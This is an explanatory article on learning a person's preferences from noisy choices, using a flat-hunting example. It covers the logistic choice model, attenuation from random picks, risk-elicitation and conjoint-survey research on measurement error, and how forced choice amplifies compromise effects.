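# Learning a person's preferences from noisy choices: how much weight to give decisions made with little conviction

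## How does a computer infer what a person values from their choices?

Preference learning means estimating what a person values from their choices, ratings or comparisons. A program, called the learner, assumes a rule that connects choices to values, then searches for the values that would make the person's recorded choices most probable. The result is a number for each option that represents how much the person values it. Economists call this number utility, and computer scientists call it reward.

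Economists estimate what people value so that they can predict behaviour in situations that have never occurred. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and so has little experience of lower ones. Researchers estimated what Danish consumers value from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how they would behave under other rates. Developers of artificial intelligence have a slightly different motive. Most people can recognise a well-cleaned table or a helpful answer, but nobody can write down a formula for either, so developers use people's choices instead.

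Inferring values this way depends on choices being good evidence of them, and many are not. People choose between options they can barely tell apart, before they have made up their minds, or just to finish a questionnaire. The record usually doesn't show why a person made a choice.

Suppose Ana is looking for a flat. A rental site shows her two flats at a time and asks which she would rather live in. The site's learner has to estimate θ, the value she puts on a shorter commute, measured as the reward of living ten minutes closer to work. To keep the arithmetic simple, both flats in a pair cost the same, and the only difference the learner can see is that one is ten minutes closer to work. The reward difference within each pair is then θ.

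### The logistic choice model

If Ana always picked the flat with the higher reward, her choices would show the direction of her preference and nothing about its size. Real people are less regular, and most methods assume a choice model in which the better option is only more likely to win:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two flats, and β is the consistency parameter, which sets how reliably Ana picks the flat with the higher reward. The probability that she picks flat A is 50% when the rewards are equal, and it approaches 100% but never reaches it as r(A) rises above r(B). When β is 0, she picks at random whatever the rewards. As β increases, her probability of picking the flat with the higher reward approaches 100%. If r(A) exceeds r(B) by 2, she picks flat A 88% of the time when β = 1 and 62% of the time when β = 0.25, even though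 her values are the same in both cases.

The formula has several names because several fields arrived at it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the Bradley-Terry model for pairs, the multinomial logit model (the economists' term) for any number of options, and the Boltzmann distribution. AI researchers call a person whose choices follow the formula Boltzmann-rational. With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to exp(βr).

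One way to derive the logistic formula is to suppose that Ana perceives the reward of each flat plus a random disturbance, and chooses the flat with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, her choice probabilities match the formula exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same formula differently. It assumes only that a person settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

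Neither derivation specifies what the noise is. Many AI papers treat it as the person's error, which is why they call β the rationality parameter. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute it to things the person sees and the observer does not. For example, Ana may be entirely sure about taking the more distant flat because it has a balcony. If the learner has no data on balconies, her choices about commuting distance will look inconsistent. A low β can therefore result from gaps in the learner's knowledge as well as in Ana's, so it is not a reliable measure of how sure she was.

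### Working backwards with maximum likelihood

The choice model predicts choices from a person's values, so the learner has to work backward from the choices to the values. The standard method is maximum likelihood. The learner tries different values of θ, computes how probable each one makes the observed choices, and keeps the one that makes them most probable.

Say Ana answers 50 pairs and picks the nearer flat in 44. With β set to 1, a θ of 2 makes those answers about 28 times as probable as a θ of 1 would, and about 8 times as probable as a θ of 3. The best estimate is the θ at which the model predicts the observed share, 88%, and that is almost exactly 2. The estimate is finite only because six choices went the other way. If she had picked the nearer flat all 50 times, the likelihood would keep rising with θ, and no finite value would be the best estimate. The same problem arises with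 a single choice. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* gives the example of an option worth twice as much as its rival and one worth ten times as much. A person would choose either one over its rival, so an observer cannot tell from the choice alone which it was.

Some choices affect the estimate more than others. At θ = 2, the model already assigns a high probability to Ana picking the nearer flat, so each time she does, the choice pulls the estimate up by 0.12, while each pick of the farther flat pulls it down by 0.88. The estimate settles where the 44 upward pulls balance the six downward ones. Each unexpected choice therefore has about seven times as much influence as an expected one, and if Ana made some of the six while distracted, those choices have influenced the estimate much more than they should have.

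However many pairs she answers, her choices can't determine the absolute level of the rewards or their scale. Adding 10 to the reward of every flat leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because the formula contains only differences between rewards. The scale is undetermined because β and θ enter the formula only as a product. With β set to 0.25, the same 44 choices give a θ of about 8. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* describes the usual solution, which is to set the scale of the noise to 1 by convention. Kaufmann and colleagues note that to estimate β separately, a learner needs some choices for which it already knows the rewards.

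A wrong β may not matter much if Ana's true β is the same for every choice. If the pairs also differed in rent, the learner could compare the value of ten minutes with the value of €100 a month. A wrong β would multiply both values by the same factor, so it would not change their ratio. But the ratio can be wrong if Ana is consistent about some pairs and erratic about others.

### Where the model is in use

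Inverse reinforcement learning applies the choice model to behaviour over time. It infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns by trial and error how to earn as much of it as possible. Suppose the site asks Ana nothing and only logs which flats she looks up, which viewings she books and which she cancels. Booking a viewing has little value in itself, so the learner scores each action by the total reward Ana can expect from that point on, and makes the action's probability proportional to exp(β × that total). Multiplying the probabilities of her successive actions gives the likelihood of the whole search, and the learner looks for the reward function that makes this likelihood highest. This takes a lot of computation, because each candidate reward function poses a new planning problem. Even so, Rawat and Rust describe its use on 110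 million Google Maps trips, from which a model with 360 million parameters learned how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit chatbots to people's tastes, applies the model to explicit comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then pay annotators to say which of two answers is better, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its answers get higher scores. The reward model is also trained by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability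 that the logistic formula gives to the annotators' picks. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that when the score is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. Estimating Ana's θ is the same problem with one feature instead of several thousand.

The standard RLHF training formula omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 for every comparison, whether the annotator was certain or guessing. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work mostly either omitted β or chose one fixed value, even across tasks as different as giving a demonstration and comparing two. Inverse reinforcement learning is sometimes a little more flexible. The common baseline that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without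 an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses can give each person a different β, but it fixes these values before fitting the reward and applies the same value to everything one person does. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a constant β treats all of an annotator's judgements as equally reliable. They are among a growing number of researchers who let β vary from one comparison to the next.

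### Four sources of doubt

Conviction is how firmly a person believes, when choosing, that the chosen option is the better one for them. The logistic model has no term for it. Ana may lack conviction for at least four reasons, and these need to be treated differently.

Ana faces a near tie between a flat 25 minutes from work and one 26 minutes away. She knows exactly what she wants, and she values the two flats almost equally. With θ at 2 per ten minutes, the reward difference is 0.2, so at β = 1 the model gives the nearer flat a 55% chance of being chosen. The model therefore predicts that she will waver, and her wavering is useful evidence that the two rewards are close.

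**Outcome uncertainty.** One flat would save Ana twenty minutes, which she values at 4, but only if the city opens a planned tram line. Another would certainly save her ten minutes, which she values at 2. She puts the chance of the tram at 30%, so the first flat is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to her. She takes the second with some unease because she is unsure about the tram, though she knows how much she values a shorter commute. A learner that knows her odds can recover θ from such choices, and *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that more uncertainty makes this easier in some of the settings it studies. But a learner that assumes she knew the tram was coming will conclude that she turned down a shorter commute, and will lower its estimate of θ.

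Ana may have an **unsettled preference**. She has always walked to work and doesn't know whether forty minutes on a train would wear her down or give her time to read, so there may be no stable θ for the learner to find. To an observer, this looks like a near tie. Lee and Coricelli (2020) argue in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making* that the difficulty of a choice depends on how certain a person is about each option's value, as well as on the difference between the values, which psychologists long used as the only measure. An experiment in *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* also suggests that certainty matters, since participants who were more confident about the values of both items chose more consistently with their earlier ratings.

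Some choices result from inattention. It is late, and Ana is on her fortieth pair of flats, so she taps the one on the left just to finish. She may have well-defined preferences, θ, but this tap doesn't depend on them.

A person can have clear values and still face a near tie or an uncertain outcome, and in both cases the choice follows from those values. When a preference is unsettled, there may be no clear value behind the choice, and an inattentive choice does not express the person's values even if they are clear. All four can produce the same inconsistent answers. If a learner discounts every hesitant choice, it discards the near ties, which it had already modelled correctly. If it accepts every choice, the careless ones pull its estimate of θ towards zero, an effect known as attenuation. Noise can also distort the estimate in other ways. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and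 Loomes, 2017) shows that when a person's preferences fluctuate and their responses are noisy too, someone whose underlying preference is for the highest expected value can look systematically averse to risk, or fond of it.

### Ignorance and inconsistency as part of the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) is an early argument against treating people's departures from optimal choice as random noise when inferring their values, as most methods did at the time. The paper argues that these departures are systematic, and that treating them as noise leads to wrong conclusions about what people value. Its example is a person who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

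To fix this, they built the departures into the choice model. They kept the exponential formula but gave the simulated person beliefs, which could be false, and a tendency to overweight immediate rewards. The learner then inferred values, beliefs and impatience together. In one test, a person walking to lunch chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the café trip, the person took a long detour that avoided passing the doughnut shop. A standard learner would infer that the person prefers doughnuts and treat the café trip as noise. The richer model gave a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the café, because it explained the detour as an effort to avoid temptation. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% also judged that the person prefers the café.

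That is modest support. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so an even split remains possible, and agreement with onlookers does not establish what a walker wants. The same detour would also make sense if the person had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, and a few observed trips often cannot separate the explanations. The argument against lumping everything into β still holds, though. The person heading for the closed noodle shop, like Ana with her tram line, has clear values but bad information. Temptation is different, since a person giving in to a doughnut may feel no doubt at all.

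When preferences are unsettled, the model must also account for the person not yet knowing their own values. One model in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) keeps the exponential formula and β, but replaces the true reward with the person's current estimate of it, and assumes that this estimate approaches the truth with experience. On that assumption, Ana's choices after a winter of commuting by train are generally better evidence of θ than her choices in her first week of looking.

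## What do random picks do to the inferred values?

A random pick, such as Ana's late-night tap on the left-hand flat, is a choice whose probability does not depend on the rewards of the options. If the site puts the nearer flat on either side equally often, half of such taps land on it. Suppose that a share ε of her picks are random, and that she makes the others as the logistic model describes, taking the nearer flat with probability p. The site then sees her take the nearer flat this often:

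observed frequency = (1 − ε)p + ε/2

Suppose Ana's true θ is 2, so the probability p that she picks the nearer flat when she thinks about it is 88%, and suppose the share ε of picks she makes at random is 0.4. Out of 500 pairs, she thinks about 300 and picks the nearer flat in about 264 of them. She picks at random in the other 200 and gets the nearer flat in about 100, for a total of 364 out of 500, or 73%. A learner that assumes she thought about every pick will infer the θ at which the logistic formula gives 73%, which is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. The random picks have roughly halved the inferred value of a shorter commute.

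More data does not correct this attenuation. If Ana answered 5,000 pairs with the same share of careless taps, the estimate would still be about 0.99, but with less uncertainty.

Random picks shrink large values more than small ones. When ε is 0.4, true differences of 1, 2 and 4 are inferred as 0.57, 0.99 and 1.32. However large the true difference, the inferred one can't exceed 1.39, because even a person who would never knowingly take the worse flat takes it in 20% of pairs. Small differences are multiplied by roughly 1 − ε. In that range, random picks do about as much harm as a wrong β. The inferred values are too low, but their ratios are nearly right and their order is exactly right.

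Random picks never change the order of single inferred values, because a higher p always gives a higher observed frequency. But they can change the order of sums. Suppose one flat has a single advantage worth 4 to Ana, and another has three advantages worth 1 each. She prefers the first, by 4 to 3. A learner that has estimated each advantage from its own set of pairs scores the first flat 1.32 and the second 1.71, so it wrongly recommends the second.

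A few random picks are enough to distort the estimate of a strong preference. With no random picks, Ana would take the worse flat less than twice in 100 pairs when the true difference is 4. If 5% of her picks are random, she would take it two or three more times, and the estimated difference would drop from 4 to 3.1. The same 5% would lower an estimate of 1 only to 0.94.

Lowering β does not reproduce this pattern. A person with a low β almost always chooses correctly if the difference between the options is large enough, whereas a person who picks at random 40% of the time gets a fifth of the easy pairs wrong, however easy they are. A learner that sees choices on both easy and hard pairs can therefore distinguish random picks from a low β. Economists often give random picks their own term in the choice model, called a tremble.

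### Carelessness on one topic

Suppose the site also estimates how much Ana values a quiet street. Her true value is 2, the same as for living ten minutes closer to work. She answers the commuting questions first, with care. By the time she reaches the questions about quiet streets, she is tired, and 40% of her picks are random. The learner estimates 2 for the commute and 0.99 for the quiet street, which makes it look as if she values quiet half as much.

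This error changes which flats the site recommends. If a quiet flat is seven minutes farther from work than a noisy one, Ana would gain 2 from the quiet and lose 1.4 from the longer trip, so she would choose the quiet flat. The learner estimates the gain at 0.99 and the loss at 1.4, so the site recommends the noisy one. Giving Ana her own β does not help, because a single β rescales both values by the same factor. Shuffling the questions would spread her tiredness over both topics, but it would not help if questions about noise bored her wherever they appeared.

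Uneven noise causes the same problem in comparisons between people. If Ben cares about commuting as much as Ana does but answers 40% of his questions at random, the site infers that he minds a long commute half as much as she does. This error can arise in any comparison of how much two groups value something, and economists have documented it well in research on attitudes to risk.

### Two questionnaires, two attitudes to risk

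Several experiments had found that people who score lower on intelligence tests are more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that these people were only choosing more randomly, and that the usual questionnaire made random choices look like caution.

The questionnaire is a price list with ten rows, each offering a choice between a safer and a riskier lottery, both decided by a coin toss. In the first of the two lists, the safer lottery always pays 30 or 50 Danish crowns, an average of 40. The riskier one pays either 5 crowns or a top prize that rises from 60 crowns in the first row to 220 in the last. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payment, takes the safer lottery in the first two rows and switches to the riskier one in the third, where its average reaches 42.5. Someone who makes more safe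 choices appears more risk-averse.

If a risk-neutral person picks at random in a share e of the rows, those picks can turn at most two safe choices into risky ones but up to eight risky choices into safe ones. The expected number of safe choices is 2(1 − e/2) + 8(e/2), or 2 + 3e. The person therefore looks more cautious than they are, and this bias grows with e.

The second list has different prizes, so a risk-neutral person switches later, after five safe choices. Random picks also produce five safe choices out of ten on average, so they do not bias this person's result. But most people are somewhat cautious and switch even later, so random picks make them look less cautious than they are. The table gives the expected number of safe choices when 40% of the picks are random.

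| | First list, no random picks | First list, 40% random | Second list, no random picks | Second list, 40% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral person | 2 | 3.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Mildly cautious person | 3 | 3.8 | 7 | 6.2 |

If people with low test scores pick at random more often, they should look more averse to risk than others in the first list and less averse in the second. To test this, Andersson and colleagues had Denmark's statistics office invite a random sample of adults aged 18 to 80 to an online experiment with real payments. In 2008, 2,334 people completed the first list and a test of 20 visual puzzles. About a year later, 1,396 of them completed the second list. The analysis left out anyone who chose the same side in all ten rows.

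The correlation did reverse. People who solved more puzzles made fewer safe choices in the first list (a correlation of −0.07) and more in the second (+0.11). The reversal also appeared among the 905 people who were in both analyses. Aversion to risk cannot both fall and rise with the same test score in the same people, so at least one of these correlations was a product of the list. Both correlations are small, with test scores accounting for about 1% or less of the variation in safe choices. The reversal also doesn't prove that the errors were random, because some people may like to switch near the middle of any list, which would pull their answers towards five too.

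*Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by the same team, fitted one choice model to both lists to try to separate caution from carelessness. The model's parameter γ measures aversion to risk and is 0 for a risk-neutral person and 0.3 for the mildly cautious person in the table. The model also has two noise terms. One makes γ fluctuate from choice to choice, and the other, ω, represents trembles. The probability of a choice is (1 − 2ω) times its ordinary probability, plus ω, which is the formula at the start of this section with ω equal to ε/2. When the model assigned everyone the same noise, the estimate of ω was 0.256, which means that about half of all picks were random.

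When the model assumed equal noise for everyone, γ was 0.0088 lower for each additional puzzle solved, a difference barely significant at the 10% level. When the model let noise vary with test scores, age, education and personality, the difference shrank to 0.0065 and was no longer significant. Test scores were linked much more clearly to noise, with about two percentage points fewer random picks for each additional puzzle solved. Random picks also became more common with age, by roughly five percentage points per decade.

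The fall from 0.0088 to 0.0065 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so there may still be a modest real link between test scores and caution. The reversed correlations are better evidence that noise had misled earlier researchers. However, agreeable people and people open to new experience were more averse to risk, and those links hardly changed when the model allowed noise to vary.

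The 2018 estimates also depended heavily on the questions. With the first list alone, letting noise vary barely reduced the link between test scores and caution, from 0.0148 to 0.0130, and it remained highly significant. Some of the link also remained when the model used both lists but assumed equal noise for everyone. A single lopsided list provides little information for distinguishing a cautious person from a careless one, since both make extra safe choices. Ana's site would have a similar difficulty if it asked about quiet only in pairs where she valued the difference equally. A low share of quiet flats could then mean a weak preference or frequent random tapping, and the site would need pairs with larger and smaller differences to help distinguish the two.

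The wider literature supports the suspicion about test scores. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 correlations from 30 studies with 18,422 participants and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. It also calculated that someone picking at random would look risk-averse in 58% of the studies and risk-seeking in 23%. For example, one widely used list has 20 rows, each offering a choice between a 50% chance of $300 and a sure sum that rises from $0 to $190 down the list. A risk-neutral person gambles in about 15 rows, while someone picking at random gambles in about 10 and so looks risk-averse.

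Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that lopsided tasks explain why earlier studies disagreed. That explanation is less secure than their overall result because their classification of the tasks contains errors. In their summary of the studies, they class the $300 list as one that makes random picks look risk-seeking, which contradicts their own worked example. An earlier meta-analysis by Lilleholt, which also covered tasks where people learn the odds by experience, did find a weak link for gambles over gains.

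### Asking the same question twice

The Danish team could estimate noise because each person answered twenty closely related questions. Most questionnaires don't include such a set, but a researcher can still ask people the same question twice and count how often their answers agree.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, did this for a common type of survey in political science and marketing. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two profiles, such as two candidates or two housing developments, whose attributes the researcher draws at random. The random draws let the researcher estimate how much each attribute raises or lowers a profile's chance of being chosen. The team ran 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents. As part of this work, they repeated eight published studies with 3,289 people. Each person made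 five choices for a study and then saw the first pair again, with left and right swapped.

Agreement between the two answers ranged from 73% to 81% across the eight studies and averaged 77%, compared with the 50% expected from random picks. The repeated question came only moments after the original, and no respondent reported noticing it.

The new estimates of each attribute's effect nevertheless matched the published ones closely, with a median correlation of 0.9 within a study. But if people answer as carelessly the second time as the first, both sets of estimates shrink by the same amount and still match, so a successful replication does not rule out attenuation.

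To work out the shrinkage, Clayton and colleagues assume that each person prefers one of the two profiles and reports the other with probability τ, independently each time. The two answers agree if the person reports the true preference twice or the wrong one twice:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Solving for the error rate τ gives (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1))/2. At 75% agreement, τ is about 0.15. This error rate would result if about 29% of picks were random and the rest were right, because a random pick is wrong half the time.

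Suppose a share s of people truly prefer a profile. They choose it with probability 1 − τ, and everyone else chooses it by mistake with probability τ. The observed share is therefore s(1 − τ) + (1 − s)τ, or τ + (1 − 2τ)s. An attribute's effect is the difference between the shares with and without it. The first τ cancels in the subtraction, so the observed effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2τ. The researcher corrects the estimate by dividing by this factor, which is 0.71 at 75% agreement. If a candidate's tax policy appears to add 10 percentage points of support, the corrected effect is 14 points.

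The factor of 0.71 applies to percentages. Rewards shrink by a different amount because the logistic formula is nonlinear. At the same error rate, a reward difference of 2 would be inferred as about 1.2.

Screening out inattentive people removes only part of the problem. When one of the surveys repeated its questions after a week, respondents who passed an attention check gave the same answers 81% of the time, compared with 69% for those who failed it. Plainer questions helped more. In a separate survey, also repeated after a week, people gave the same answers to three ordinary questions about party and policy 87% to 97% of the time, compared with 80% for the conjoint choices.

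Researchers can sometimes estimate agreement from existing data that contains no repeated question. In an ordinary conjoint survey, some of the pairs a person sees are more alike than others. Clayton and colleagues plotted agreement against the number of attributes that differed between two pairs, then extended the line to zero differences. In all eight studies, the result was close to the agreement they had measured directly.

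The correction also assumes that the two errors are independent. If a respondent misreads an attribute the same way both times, the two answers agree despite the mistake, so the estimate of τ is too low. A respondent who always taps the left-hand profile makes the estimate too high. The repeated question swaps the sides, so this person's two answers always disagree, which is more often than they would if the person picked at random.

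### Contradiction without carelessness

A larger problem for preference learning is that this method assumes a fixed preference for each pair, so it counts every contradiction as an error. But in the logistic model, Ana contradicts herself even when she pays full attention. At θ = 2 she takes the nearer flat 88% of the time, so her answers to a repeated pair agree with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%. The correction would treat all her choices of the farther flat as mistakes and raise the 88% to 100%. No finite θ fits 100%, so a learner that applied the correction before fitting the logistic model would get no finite estimate of θ.

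In their appendix, Clayton and colleagues accept that researchers should not use the correction if people's contradictions come entirely from this kind of variation, which economists call random utility. They argue that random utility does not describe their respondents well. If near ties caused the contradictions, people should contradict themselves less when the options differ more. The team showed 474 respondents pairs of housing developments that ranged from nearly alike to very different, repeated the pairs a week later, and found no such trend.

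This test is weaker than it looks because two very different buildings can be equally attractive. A person may find it as hard to choose between a small block of cheap flats next door and a tall, expensive one two miles away as between two similar blocks. In another of the team's surveys, where overall agreement was 88%, people contradicted themselves more often when both candidates came from the same party, as we would expect if those candidates were nearly tied. Some of the 15% error rate therefore probably comes from people wavering between close options. For a learner that uses the logistic model, those errors are evidence about the rewards, and only the rest need correcting.

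### When errors reverse a result

As long as τ is constant and below one half, errors can shrink an effect but never change its sign. The sign can change when τ varies. Suppose a policy raises a candidate's support by 30 points among younger respondents and by 24 points among older ones. If younger respondents give the same answer to a repeated question 70% of the time and older ones 90%, the observed effects are 19 and 21 points. The difference between the groups has changed sign, so the policy seems to matter more to the older group.

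Clayton and colleagues found real cases of this. In one of the eight studies, Republicans appeared more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, and the correction reversed the comparison. In another, men and women appeared to differ by 4 points in how they judged immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorization. After correction the gap was half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Across 1,870 comparisons between groups, the correction enlarged the difference in 82%, reduced it in 12% and reversed it in 5%. These proportions may not hold in ordinary research, because four of the eleven ways the team divided respondents were by attentiveness, speed or device, and such groups are especially likely to differ in how noisy their choices are.

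A single overall result can also be reversed if the error rate depends on what people prefer. Suppose 60% of renters prefer flat A but report B by mistake 30% of the time, perhaps because A's advantages are hard to find in the description. The other 40% prefer B and report A by mistake only 5% of the time. The observed share for A is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44%, so most renters appear to prefer B. Asking the question twice would show 71% agreement, and correcting with one average error rate estimated from that figure would lower A's share further, to 41%. Clayton and colleagues' formula allows τ to vary between people, but only if it is unrelated to their preferences. The same problem arises when doubt pushes people towards one option, such as the familiar one.

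In their surveys, noise depended much more on who answered than on which profiles they saw. The team measured agreement for 48 pairs of news articles in two samples. The pairs that produced more agreement in one sample did not reliably do so in the other (a correlation of 0.23, which could be due to chance). When they grouped the same respondents by personal characteristics, the correlation was 0.85. Younger, male and non-white respondents often had lower agreement. The team therefore recommends using one error rate for all profiles, but a separate rate for each group researchers want to compare.

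This finding is only partly reassuring about Ana's quiet street. Each conjoint question presents all the attributes together, so a tired respondent is careless about all of them at once. The site instead asks Ana about one topic at a time, and agreement varied by about ten points across the three ordinary single-topic questions, so the site would need to repeat some questions on each topic.

It would also need many repeats. Showing Ana one pair twice gives almost no information about her error rate, because it only produces one agreement or disagreement. Clayton and colleagues suggest collecting at least a hundred or so repeated answers for each rate being estimated. A survey can do this by repeating one question to a hundred people, and a developer could do the same with annotators, who are also inconsistent. But a site that wants separate rates for Ana's answers about commuting and about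 quiet would need all the repeated answers for both to come from her, and she would start tapping the left option again long before she finished.

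## What do unsure people pick when they are made to choose?

Ana's late-night taps were split evenly between the nearer and the farther flats. People who are paying attention but can't decide tend instead to favour a particular kind of option when they have to answer, such as the one in the middle or the one they already know. This tendency can reverse an inferred preference, which random picks don't do.

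The formula for random picks needs only one change to show this. Suppose Ana makes a share ε of her picks in doubt, and takes the nearer flat in a share d of those:

observed frequency = (1 − ε)p + εd

When d is one half, this is the old formula. Suppose the farther flats are all in the district where Ana already lives. Familiarity doesn't matter to her once she has made up her mind, but when she is unsure she picks the familiar district four times out of five, so d is 0.2. With ε at 0.4 and a true θ of 2, she takes the nearer flat 61% of the time, and the site infers a θ of 0.44. If she picked at random when unsure, it would infer 0.99. If her true θ is 0.5, she takes the nearer flat only 45% of the time, and the site infers −0.19, which would mean she prefers a longer commute.

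### Who declines to choose

In a forced choice, the person cannot abstain, defer or declare a tie. All of Ana's choices so far have been forced. Marketing researchers have studied what happens when people are allowed to decline, and their findings help identify who is most affected by a forced choice.

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, asked 190 students to imagine shopping for speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. Some saw a single attractive product. Others saw it next to a second product that was either about as attractive or clearly worse. Everyone could choose to wait and gather more information or look for other brands. On average, 59% chose to buy when they saw one product. Adding a similarly attractive one reduced this to about 48%, while adding a worse one raised it to about 73%.

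The logistic model instead predicts that if 59% of people buy when there is one product, 74% will buy when there are two equally good ones, assuming that not buying is one more option with a fixed reward. If the second product is worse, purchases should still rise, but by less.

Dhar proposes that people hesitate to commit when no option stands out. They might instead dislike making trade-offs, but students were about as likely to put off the decision when the two attractive products differed on two features as when they differed on four. Or students who saw two good products on sale may have expected to find more elsewhere. To test this, Dhar showed 300 students the same five products before narrowing the choice to one or two, and the shifts were similar.

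In a smaller experiment, 30 students thought aloud as they chose. They put off 44% of the choices between evenly matched products and 22% of those where one was clearly better. When students put off an evenly matched choice, they had made an average of 2.6 remarks in favour of one product and 2.4 in favour of the other. When they did choose, they had made an average of 2.6 remarks in favour of the product they chose and 1.4 in favour of the other.

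The way a researcher asks the question can also create this kind of doubt. In another of Dhar's experiments, some students first rated how much each feature of two products attracted them or put them off. They then declined to choose 17 percentage points more often than students who had only read the descriptions. Rating the features had made the two products seem closer in overall appeal. *The Decision-Conflict Logit* (Gerasimou, 2020) adds such hesitation to the logistic model by giving "no choice" a reward that changes with the difficulty of the decision. In one version, this reward rises as the options get closer in value.

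### The pull of the middle

Without a no-choice option, hesitant people have to pick one of the products. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure of their preferences take the option they can best justify. He predicted and found that a product gains share when it becomes the compromise between two others, which researchers now call the compromise effect. In 2003 Dhar and Simonson argued that a no-choice option therefore takes most of its share from the options people pick when unsure, so forcing a choice inflates the share of those options. One is the compromise option, which is in the middle only because of the other options. Another is the all-average option, such as a flat with average rent, an average commute and average noise.

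Suppose a site asks 100 renters to choose between an expensive flat near the centre, a cheap one far out and one in between. Seventy of them know what they want and 30 don't. The table shows what the site would record if the 30 picked at random and if 24 of them took the middle flat.

| | The 70 who know | All 100, unsure renters pick at random | All 100, unsure renters favour the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
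| Near and expensive | 30 | 40 | 33 |
| In between | 16 | 26 | 40 |
| Far and cheap | 24 | 34 | 27 |

The lean moves the middle flat from last place to first.

If the 30 could decline and all of them did, the site would record the first column. Real no-choice options may not work so neatly. *Rejectable Choice Sets* (Parker and Schrift, 2011) argues that merely offering such an option affects how people decide, even when they don't select it. Still, letting people decline seems to improve the choices they make. In one experiment, participants who could defer at a small cost generally made more consistent active choices than those who had to choose. How a learner should record the deferrals is a separate problem.

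A later series of experiments tested whether doubt causes the compromise effect. The researchers used vacuum cleaners and waxing machines, the two products that students in a pilot study knew least about. In the first experiment, 252 students chose from either two or three models, and the third model made one of the original two the middle option. Some students saw complete descriptions, while the others saw descriptions that each left out a different attribute.

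When students chose between two vacuum cleaners with complete descriptions, 50% chose the one that would become the middle option once a third model was added. With all three models available, 67% of those who chose one of the original two chose it. When the descriptions were incomplete, the same share rose from 47% to 83%. Results for the waxing machines were similar, with the share rising 19 points when descriptions were complete and 37 points when they were incomplete.

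In the logistic model, a third option cannot change the ratio in which people choose the first two. A learner using that model would infer from the pairs with missing information that the two vacuum cleaners had nearly equal rewards, with a difference of −0.12. It would infer from the sets of three a difference of 1.59 in favour of the middle one. Variety in the students' tastes does not explain the change, because the third vacuum cleaner was more like the middle one than the other extreme, so it should have drawn more students away from the middle one.

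The second experiment let half of its 400 students choose nothing. When students had to choose a vacuum cleaner, adding a third model raised the middle one's share by 39 percentage points when information was missing and 16 when it was complete. When they could decline, its share fell by 21 and 27 points respectively, and missing information no longer made a significant difference. The results for waxing machines followed the same pattern. Each condition had only about 50 students making imaginary purchases, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

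The third experiment provides the most direct evidence about doubt. All 336 participants, business students, saw incomplete product descriptions, and the researchers asked some of them to guess the missing values before choosing. Although the guesses added no real information about the products, the participants who made them reported less doubt, and the middle vacuum cleaner gained only 15 points among them, compared with 39 among the rest.

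All of these experiments presented products as lists of features. Simonson also studied the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option draws people towards the option it resembles. Frederick, Baskin and Lee (2014) caution in *The Limits of Attraction* that this effect may occur only with stylised descriptions. The compromise effect could likewise be weaker on a site where Ana looks at photographs of flats.

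### The pull of a mental default

Unsure people also lean when they have to give a number. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, suppose that a person arrives at an answer by thinking about the problem, but knows that this thinking is unreliable. The person then compromises between that considered answer and a default, the answer they would have given without any thought:

response = λ × considered answer + (1 − λ) × default

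The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and falls as the person's thinking becomes noisier. Enke and Graeber point out that average responses would look the same if people gave their considered answer with probability λ and otherwise answered at random around the default. This second interpretation matches the formula for Ana's picks, with ε = 1 − λ and the default as d.

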